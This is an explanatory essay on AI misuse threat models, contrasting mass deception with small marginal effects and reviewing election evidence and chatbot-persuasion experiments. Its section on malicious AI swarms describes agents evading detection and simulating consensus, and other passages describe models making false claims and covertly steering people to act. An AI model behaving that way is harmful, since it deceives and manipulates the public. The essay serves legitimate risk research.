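# Small Marginal Effects and Mass Deception as Threat Models for AI Misuse

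## Two models of how AI influence could do harm

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm. It can target computers, as when an attacker has a model write malicious code, or people, as when a campaign, a government or a criminal uses AI to change what others believe or do. The tools for influencing people include chatbots that argue a case, programs that write messages by the million, and generators of realistic voices, pictures and video. Scholars, governments and AI companies have warned about these uses, but they have different ideas of how influence causes harm.

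Two invented cases show how different the models are. In the first, a fabricated video of a prime minister confessing to a crime appears a week before an election, and half the country believes it. In the second, a fraudster has a language model write a text message about an unpaid delivery fee and sends it to ten million phones. One in every 50,000 people on the list pays, and the rest ignore the message or never see it. The scale of belief in the first case is invented, but fabricated campaign videos do exist. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported on a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) involving the candidates Ken Paxton and James Talarico in the US midterm campaign.

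Either case could be developed into a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the term to AI misuse, where the aim is to identify plausible ways a model's capabilities could lead to harm and work out what those capabilities would offer a given attacker. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that "threat" implies an attacker, so harms without one need some other kind of analysis.

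In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to write down the steps an attacker must take, in order, along with the key assumptions and variables. The advice is about cyber attacks but fits influence at least as well, because a warning about "AI persuasion" can easily omit how many people the attacker must persuade, and of what.

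The choice of threat model also decides what evaluators test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out a process in which evaluators identify the decision the evaluation will inform, choose a threat model and scenario, derive the capabilities an AI system would need, and then set the level at which those capabilities count as dangerous. An evaluator who starts from the fabricated video will test whether a system can overturn people's convictions. One who starts from the scam will test whether it can cheaply produce millions of passable messages, so the same system could look harmless on the first test and dangerous on the second.

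### What each model assumes

In the mass deception model, harm occurs only if a large share of a population comes to believe something false. The attacker needs very wide reach and a large effect on each person, because many people must adopt a belief they did not hold. The attacker succeeds if the false belief becomes common enough to change a collective outcome, such as the result of an election.

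Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, describes and rejects a scenario of this type in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. In that scenario, targeted adverts and sophisticated disinformation bombard an unwitting public until people end up "entirely rethinking their votes". In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay break a closely related argument into premises that can each fail separately. For the argument to hold, AI must increase the production of misinformation more than that of reliable information, the misinformation must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then persuade them.

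Formal risk assessments sometimes lean toward the mass model too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the danger of persuasion as large-scale shifts in public attitudes on critical topics, and links high success rates in changing opinions to manipulation of a whole society. This definition does not strictly require falsehood, but it rests on the mass model's assumption that a dangerous system changes many people's minds by a lot.

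In the small-effects model, harm requires only a small change in behaviour, spread over many people or concentrated on a chosen few. An attacker who spreads the effect needs wide reach but can fail with nearly everyone. Concentrating it takes very little reach if the attacker chooses the right people, such as clerks who can authorise a bank transfer or voters in one close district. Either kind of attack can succeed without changing what the wider public believes. A fraudster measures success by the number of payments, and a political operative by how many of the opponent's supporters stayed at home.

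The two models are vulnerable to different evidence. Evidence that nearly everyone dismisses fabricated videos would seriously weaken the mass deception model but barely affect the small-effects model, which already allows for that. Proof that messages seldom reach people would weaken both, though it would weaken the concentrated version of the small-effects model least. Simon and Altay consider strong direct effects on voters unlikely and weak, indirect ones conceivable. A sceptic about mass deception may therefore still need to answer the small-effects model.

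### Why deception and effect size are separate

Deceptiveness and power are different properties of a message, and they come in every combination. A crude true statement can be more powerful than a perfect fake.

A true message can do harm by influencing a small fraction of a large audience. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release about research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, describes a news article about a doctor who died two weeks after receiving the COVID-19 vaccine. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, and most people who scroll past a headline never open the article. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), on the same research, calls it a true story in a reputable newspaper, with tens of millions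 of views on Facebook. A fact-checker looking for false statements would have found none. If such a headline put off one reader in a thousand (an invented figure), 20,000 out of 20 million readers would skip a vaccine they would otherwise have had.

The delivery-fee scam is the reverse. It is an outright lie that fails with almost everybody and still makes money. A large effect also doesn't require a lie. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a genuine photograph may greatly change the victim's behavior without deceiving anybody. Simon and Altay observe that people who want to mislead in politics can "simply twist or frame true facts" and don't need high-quality fakes.

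"Potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure," Allen said in the MIT Sloan release. Whether a message is true or false can affect the harm only through these two factors. For example, a lie may be more persuasive, or a platform may remove it sooner.

### The equation for expected harm

Some harm is additive, meaning that it grows with each person affected, as the money lost to fraud does. For additive harm the sum looks like this:

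**expected harm = people targeted × share exposed × change in probability of the harmful act × harm per act**

The people targeted are those on the attacker's list. Exposure means receiving the message. The harmful act is whatever the attacker wants done, such as paying a fake fee. The change in probability is how much the message changes the chance that an exposed person does it. "Expected" means averaged over many repetitions, so any single campaign may do better or worse.

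The delivery-fee scam can serve as a worked example, using only invented numbers. The fraudster targets 10 million people. Half of them see the text, so 5 million are exposed. Seeing it raises a person's chance of paying from zero to one in 25,000, which produces 200 payments. Each victim loses $2,000, including what the fraudster later takes from the card, so the expected harm is $400,000. The conversion rate, the share of people contacted who do what the sender wants, is 200 in 10 million, or one in 50,000, as in the opening case.

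Suppose the fraudster instead sends a false invoice to 1,000 finance clerks. If 80% read it, one reader in 400 approves the transfer, and each transfer is worth $200,000, then two transfers are expected to go through and the expected harm is again $400,000. The total is the same with an audience one ten-thousandth the size because a larger share of the clerks read the message, each reader is more than 60 times as likely to pay, and each payment is 100 times as large. The fraudster achieved this through selection, which means choosing who receives the message. Tailoring, which means fitting the content to the recipient, mainly affects the change in probability.

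How much of the $400,000 loss AI caused depends on what the fraudster would have done without it. The marginal effect of the AI-assisted activity is the difference between its outcome and what would have happened otherwise. If the bulk fraudster would have sent a clumsier text to the same 10 million phones and fooled one person in 100,000, 100 people would have paid anyway, and the marginal harm is $200,000. If writing and sending by hand would have limited the fraudster to a million phones at that same lower rate, only ten people would have paid, and the marginal harm is $380,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses "marginal risk" in much this sense, for cases where a model does more than replace existing tools with something similarly effective.

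The equation above resembles one that risk analysts use for other dangers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of the events that start an attack, times the probability that the whole sequence is completed, times the resulting harm. For misuse, they divide the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. They first estimate the baseline risk without language models, so that the difference from it can count as the marginal risk. Unlike their version, the equation above describes a single campaign, so it leaves out changes in the number of attackers. If AI also draws in ten new fraudsters, total yearly harm grows even if no message becomes more convincing.

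Because the four factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each factor's true value could be anywhere from a third of the guess to three times the guess, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. To account for this, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, then simulate many draws from those ranges to get a spread of possible totals.

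The equation counts acts, so a fabricated video that half a country believes adds nothing to the total until the belief changes what someone does. Anyone who regards widespread false belief as a harm in itself has to account for it separately. The equation also covers only the people who receive the message directly, which leaves out those who hear the story second-hand and the slow loss of trust in real footage. Murray and colleagues likewise do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that cascade over time.

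Threshold harm, by contrast, occurs only if the total effect passes a fixed point, such as the margin of an election. Keeping 9,000 of the leading candidate's supporters at home changes who takes office if the margin would have been 8,000 votes, but not if it would have been 10,000. The threat model in *ai company insiders can bias models for election*, a post on the forum LessWrong, depends on the claim that American election margins are small enough for AI influence to overcome.

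### How researchers measure the factors

Most of the evidence on these quantities comes from randomised experiments, which assign people at random to receive a message or not. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference between them is an estimate of the message's effect.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, defines a survey experiment as one that researchers conduct within a survey. In persuasion research, participants are usually paid to watch a video or talk to a chatbot and then answer questions. Researchers can closely control what participants see, but they usually measure opinions or intentions rather than behaviour. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives. For example, researchers might post letters to randomly chosen households and later check public records to see who voted.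 They can measure behaviour this way, but they can't be sure who opened the letters.

Researchers report effects in several units. One is the percentage point, which measures the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 51% is one point. Using points keeps small changes from sounding large. When the fraudster's conversion rate goes from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, it doubles, but it rises by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The harm equation uses the change in points.

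Studies often measure opinions on different scales, so researchers also express a change as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, a message that raises the average by 2.5 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare studies, but it doesn't show how many people would act differently. An effect of 0.1 could come from everyone changing their answer a little or from a few people changing theirs a lot.

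The remaining distinction concerns people the message never reached. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to receive the message, including those people. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About* writes it as the expected outcome with assignment minus the expected outcome without assignment. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, researchers assign 100 people to receive a treatment and 100 to a comparison group, but only 80 of the first 100 receive it. If the treatment is a reminder to vote, and 44 people in the assigned group vote compared with 40 in the comparison group, the intention-to-treat effect is four percentage points.

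The effect is larger among the people who received the reminder. If it had no effect on the 20 people who never got it, and nobody in the comparison group received one, the 80 who did get it account for the whole four-point difference. The average effect on those 80 is therefore four points divided by 0.8, or five points. EGAP warns against comparing the 80 directly with everyone who went without a reminder, because the 20 who missed it are probably not a random selection. They may have moved house or may never open their post, and such people may vote less often to begin with.

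In the harm equation, the share exposed times the change in probability is the intention-to-treat effect. A field experiment that reports this effect already accounts for people who never saw the message, so multiplying its result by the share exposed would discount for them twice. Applying a survey experiment's result directly to a whole population overstates the effect, because nearly every participant has seen the message. Political scientists distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticize research on AI persuasion for concentrating on acceptance.

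## What mass deception would require, and what elections since 2024 show

For a fabricated video to change who wins an election, someone has to make it, many voters have to see it, and a good share of them have to believe it. They then have to remember it until polling day, when it has to outweigh everything else they have heard about the candidates, including from journalists and politicians who call the video a fake.

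Take a hypothetical election with 10 million voters and a margin of 200,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the attacker needs just over 100,000 switches. Suppose half the voters see the video, a fifth of those believe it, and half of the believers still have it in mind on polling day. That leaves 500,000 people. If one in ten of them switches, the video moves 50,000 votes, about half of what the attacker needs. One in ten is probably too high, because the people readiest to believe the worst of a candidate mostly weren't going to vote for that candidate anyway.

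AI makes the first step much cheaper but helps far less with the rest. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped covert operators write more and translate better, but didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that generative AI cuts the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it. In the example above, a thousand more videos would change nothing unless they reached new voters or convinced more of those already reached. Chatbots may be an exception at the belief step, since conversations with them have changed some people's minds in experiments.

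### The forecasts for 2024

Many people expected AI to make the later steps easier as well. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, commentators predicted a "disinformation nightmare" for 2024. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the US presidential race was expected to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding voters. One 2023 forecast described a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were also significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

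The elections of 2023 and 2024 were a large test, because nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in them. Afterwards, every participant in one expert working group admitted they had expected generative AI to play a larger role.

### The case that the effects were overestimated

These forecasts and the admission come from *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), the fullest statement of the sceptical case. Simon and Altay grant most of the first step. They assume, for the sake of argument, that people will use AI to produce only misinformation, and they accept that liars gain more from cheap, polished content than newsrooms do, because liars have no reputation to lose.

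Simon and Altay's main objection is that AI-generated falsehoods would have trouble reaching voters, who already get more messages in a campaign than they can take in. Most people rely on a few news sources they trust, and those sources have so far been careful with AI. The internet also held plenty of false content before AI, and much of it went unnoticed. A review by Budak and colleagues found that exposure to such content is low and concentrated in a small group who look for it. If that group can already find as much as it wants, additional false content won't find an audience. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates.

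Liars don't need high-quality fakes. They can mislead people with an old photograph and a false caption, or with slowed-down footage. Viewers also judge a video by who shares it, so a poor phone clip from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger. A meta-analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling false news from true, and that when they err, they tend to doubt true stories rather than believe false ones.

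Repetition does not reliably get around this. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have come across before, but repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump raised belief in them among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. Other experiments found that repetition did not increase belief when people distrusted the source.

The link from belief to action is weaker still. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, yet they barely change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote, so planting a false belief may not change votes much either. In field experiments during American general elections, campaign contact and advertising also had average effects on vote choice close to zero.

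Their reply to the worry about AI companions is less convincing. They argue that long-term romantic partners rarely change each other's politics, so we shouldn't expect a chatbot to do better. But people tend to choose partners with similar views, which leaves little to change, and few deliberately campaign to change their partner's mind.

Then there is what researchers found when they went looking for AI content in the elections themselves. Simon and Altay collected these counts:

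| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Confirmed viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | Viral cases of the same kind | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% deepfakes |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
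| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |

The agreement across countries and methods is hard to dismiss, but every row is a count of items that somebody recognised as AI-made. These counts don't measure how many people saw an item or whether it changed any votes, and one well-timed clip could have more effect than a thousand that nobody watched.

The usual candidate for such a clip is a fake audio recording from Slovakia that went viral two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. It seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody has established how many votes it changed. Nadal and Jančárik, who studied the case, think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling explain both the clip's popularity and the result.

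Simon and Altay admit that the data are poor, but they argue that an effect of the size people feared would still have left traces, such as polls that missed badly or odd patterns in voter engagement. That is reasonable for a very large effect. They conclude only that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects, and say it "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence".

### Simulated agreement and lost trust

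The best reply to the sceptics concerns the steps that cheap production does not affect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes a "malicious swarm", a system of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision.

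In rough outline, a swarm's agents would map a social network and choose communities to join. They would join as ordinary members, each with its own slang and posting habits, so software that looks for copied messages would find nothing. They would then express the operator's view in varied words across many groups and like one another's posts. Readers would see what looks like independent agreement, even between people who normally disagree, and many would shift their opinions towards it because people take cues from their peers. Meanwhile, the agents would test different versions of the message and keep the ones that work.

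This does answer the point about trusted sources. People give little weight to a stranger's video, but an account that has spent six months chatting in a parents' group is no longer quite a stranger. The deception is also different, because readers may be right about every fact and wrong only about how many people hold an opinion, or who those people are. In 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming data centers for rising electricity prices. Plenty of real Americans make that complaint, so a fact-checker could have read every comment without detecting the operation.

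It is unclear whether swarms would persuade anyone. The nearest precedent is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI would remove, and add that the campaign also aimed to sow distrust. But the 2016 data also fit the explanation that the audience was narrow because few people wanted the material. In that case, more accounts posting faster would mostly reach the same one percent.

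Schroeder and colleagues present their pathways to harm as conditional, and nobody has yet shown a full swarm operating at any scale. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, concludes that the components are emerging but that wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms is unproven.

They also describe a way of reaching people that needs no human audience at first. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles are likely to be collected mainly by programs that gather training text for language models. If the material gets into a model, people could later read it in a chatbot's answer, without the website's name to put them off.

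Another objection is that fakes can do damage without fooling anyone, by making people doubt what is real. In 2024 a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes. Thousands of people had seen that crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). Politicians can exploit such doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made, a tactic known as the liar's dividend.

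The experimental evidence for a general loss of trust is thin. A small German study found that seeing a deepfake made people find all types of media less credible, even after they learned it was fake, but participants saw only one short clip and the researchers did not follow them over time. Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on sources they already trust, and note that politicians denied inconvenient evidence long before AI. But their evidence that people err towards doubting true news suggests that people are already inclined to doubt too much, even though this tendency makes mass deception harder.

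Studies of election results would miss some harms, such as people leaving politics or never running for office. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that harass a journalist or politician with thousands of seemingly spontaneous messages until the target withdraws from public life. Simon and Altay raise a similar concern about AI-generated fake nudes, which can drive women out of politics, and they think the fuss over elections distracts from it.

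### Influence operations and campaign advertising in 2026

The evidence from 2024 is two years old, and covert operations have spread further since then. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed five operations that had used its tools. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two more, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

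NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the events that led to the high rating. The Russian operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

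The operation reached far, but it wasn't mass deception. The operatives needed to fool some school staff, and the rating rests on one politician's public response, not on how many people believed anything. AI also seems to have played a modest part, and most of the operation could have gone ahead without it. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. They sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused, which makes their own account of their success somewhat unreliable. They also ran a front called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center's staff in Latin America apparently did original research in good faith, without knowing who employed them. Much of what the center published was their work rather than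 a chatbot's.

AI mattered more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 pieces in small outlets around the world. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them. Others appeared in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

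That complicates the sceptics' point about sources. AI may be unable to make readers trust a stranger, but it can help a stranger write well enough to be published by an outlet they do trust, which means convincing an editor rather than the whole readership.

OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts. This is some evidence against the swarm argument, since a swarm consists of fake accounts. But it isn't decisive, because OpenAI can study only the operations it catches, and a good swarm would be hard to catch.

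In the US midterms, the heavy users of AI were the campaigns themselves. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project called the figures "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack ads with props such as defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

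The objection that AI content rarely gets seen has little force against a campaign that buys airtime for it. The objection that political advertising seldom changes votes still applies, whether or not AI made the advertisement. The $137 million is also a measure of the advertisements' value, not of how many viewers took them for real footage.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, so they would have been little help to voters checking a suspicious clip. Like the advertising figures, these tests date from before the vote and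 don't measure any effect on it.

### Why the absence of mass deception does not settle the risk

The 2024 record justifies lower risk estimates for the mass deception model. The forecasts were specific and there were many elections, but what the forecasters described did not happen.

Part of that reassurance no longer holds, though. Simon and Altay argue that AI's effects in 2024 must have been limited because campaigns seldom used it for political persuasion. Their argument is sound for 2024, but it rests on low use and doesn't show how well AI works when campaigns do use it. Identified AI advertising by American campaigns has since grown from $50,000 to $137 million.

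The inference fails more completely for small effects. In a state with five million voters split evenly between two candidates, AI-written messages might persuade one in 500 of one candidate's supporters to stay at home. That candidate would lose 5,000 votes, enough to change the result of a close enough race, but turnout would fall by only a tenth of one percent. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so polls would not detect the change. If the messages were private and technically true, fact-checkers would have nothing to record, and the counts from India, Britain and the other countries would be the same as they are now.

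If nobody sees anything unusual in an election, that gives no reason to prefer "AI had no effect" over "AI had an effect of a tenth of a point", or the reverse, because both predict the same observation. The sceptics' points about scarce attention and stubborn voters also count against small effects, by limiting how large they can be. But to estimate their actual size, researchers have to measure how much AI influences the people it reaches.

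## How far an AI conversation moves the person who has it

Someone talking to a chatbot has already received its message, so the remaining task is to measure how much the conversation changes what that person thinks or does. Early experiments found that AI was about as persuasive as humans. Bocconi University describes one, published in March 2025, with nearly 26,000 American participants. Some read a message of about 200 words by one of 24 language models, and others read a human's message or none. A single AI message moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points on average, roughly as much as a human one, and the biggest models did only slightly better than much smaller ones.

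Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders and found almost no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations), although results varied a lot between studies. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Later experiments with newer models and longer conversations found different results.

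### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the model was instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. With the average version of the chatbot, opinion moved 9.4 points more than in a control group.

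Conversation itself accounts for part of this. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Size mattered less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. (Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of general text.)

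The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result is probably the study's most important for a threat model, because anyone can download a small open model and no company can switch it off. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

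Changing only the prompt made the model up to 27% more persuasive. The best of eight prompts was an instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to never added more than one point.

Models that gave more facts also made more errors. Fact-checking rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it had the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. A model told to produce many supporting facts apparently runs out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model that was told to make things up made more false claims and persuaded no better. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points with every setting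 at its most persuasive, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims made with those settings were inaccurate.

Facts may not be the best strategy for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to newer systems. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without the prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call a representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging. This correlation doesn't show that the urging changed opinions, because a chatbot may start suggesting phone calls once someone agrees.

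The same experiments, with 19,145 participants in all, compared seven models on two American policy questions. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the four models tested in August 2025 raised support by 20.3 points on average, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. In the second round, in November 2025, the order was the following:

| Model | Average effect on support, in percentage points |
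|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first in the August round, and Grok came last or close to last. These figures look much larger than the 9.4 points from Britain partly because Chen and his co-authors measured the share of people who supported a policy. Someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counted as a new supporter, but on a 100-point scale the same person might have moved 20 points.

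### Candidates are harder to move than issues

Most people have stronger opinions about Donald Trump than about tuition rules, so their views of him are likely to be harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 US citizens rate their preference between Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then talk to a chatbot that argued for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at around two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is small compared with the results on policy issues, but they estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point.

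Other contests produced larger effects. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, compared with almost four points for Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. This pattern fits the idea that a ten-minute conversation shifts people's views more when they have heard less about the subject beforehand. If so, an attacker would have more effect on a local referendum than on a presidential race.

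People can move along the scale without changing their vote. A Trump supporter who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 in warmth towards Harris will still vote for Trump. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. This is closer to measuring an effect on votes, but respondents answered right after hearing one side of the argument, with no rival campaign to reply.

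### AI against expert persuaders

An attacker can also hire people, so the marginal effect of AI depends on how persuasive those people would be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions, typically for about 14 minutes.

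The researchers tried hard to find strong opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid each of them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

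| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made little difference. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

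Holding the AI to human length and speed did remove its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half over each message. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims predicted very well how persuasive each kind of persuader was, human or AI. So the AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. If its arguments were also better than the debaters', that didn't show once it had to make the same number.

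A covert bot that pretends to be a volunteer or a neighbour can't send 300 words in under a second without revealing that it is a bot, so it would lose most of the lead. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and its operator could run thousands of copies. The marginal effect of using AI is the few points in the right-hand column for an organisation that already employs skilled persuaders, and the AI's whole effect of about 13 points for one that could never have afforded them.

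The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more. But the sum was tiny and the researchers had only just given it to them, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI could persuade someone to part with £500 of savings.

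### Getting people to act without changing their minds

Most of these studies measure opinions, but the small-effects model is about behaviour. If the two moved together, researchers could use changes in opinion to estimate changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults.

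Each participant talked for about seven minutes to a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions were on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. People who then said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

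The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment also used different prompts and two different petitions, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive. In the first experiment, the conversation also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the charity behind the petition when they could have redirected it. The evidence was weaker for a tedious clicking task that raised money for the charity, where the effect depended on a single petition about child poverty.

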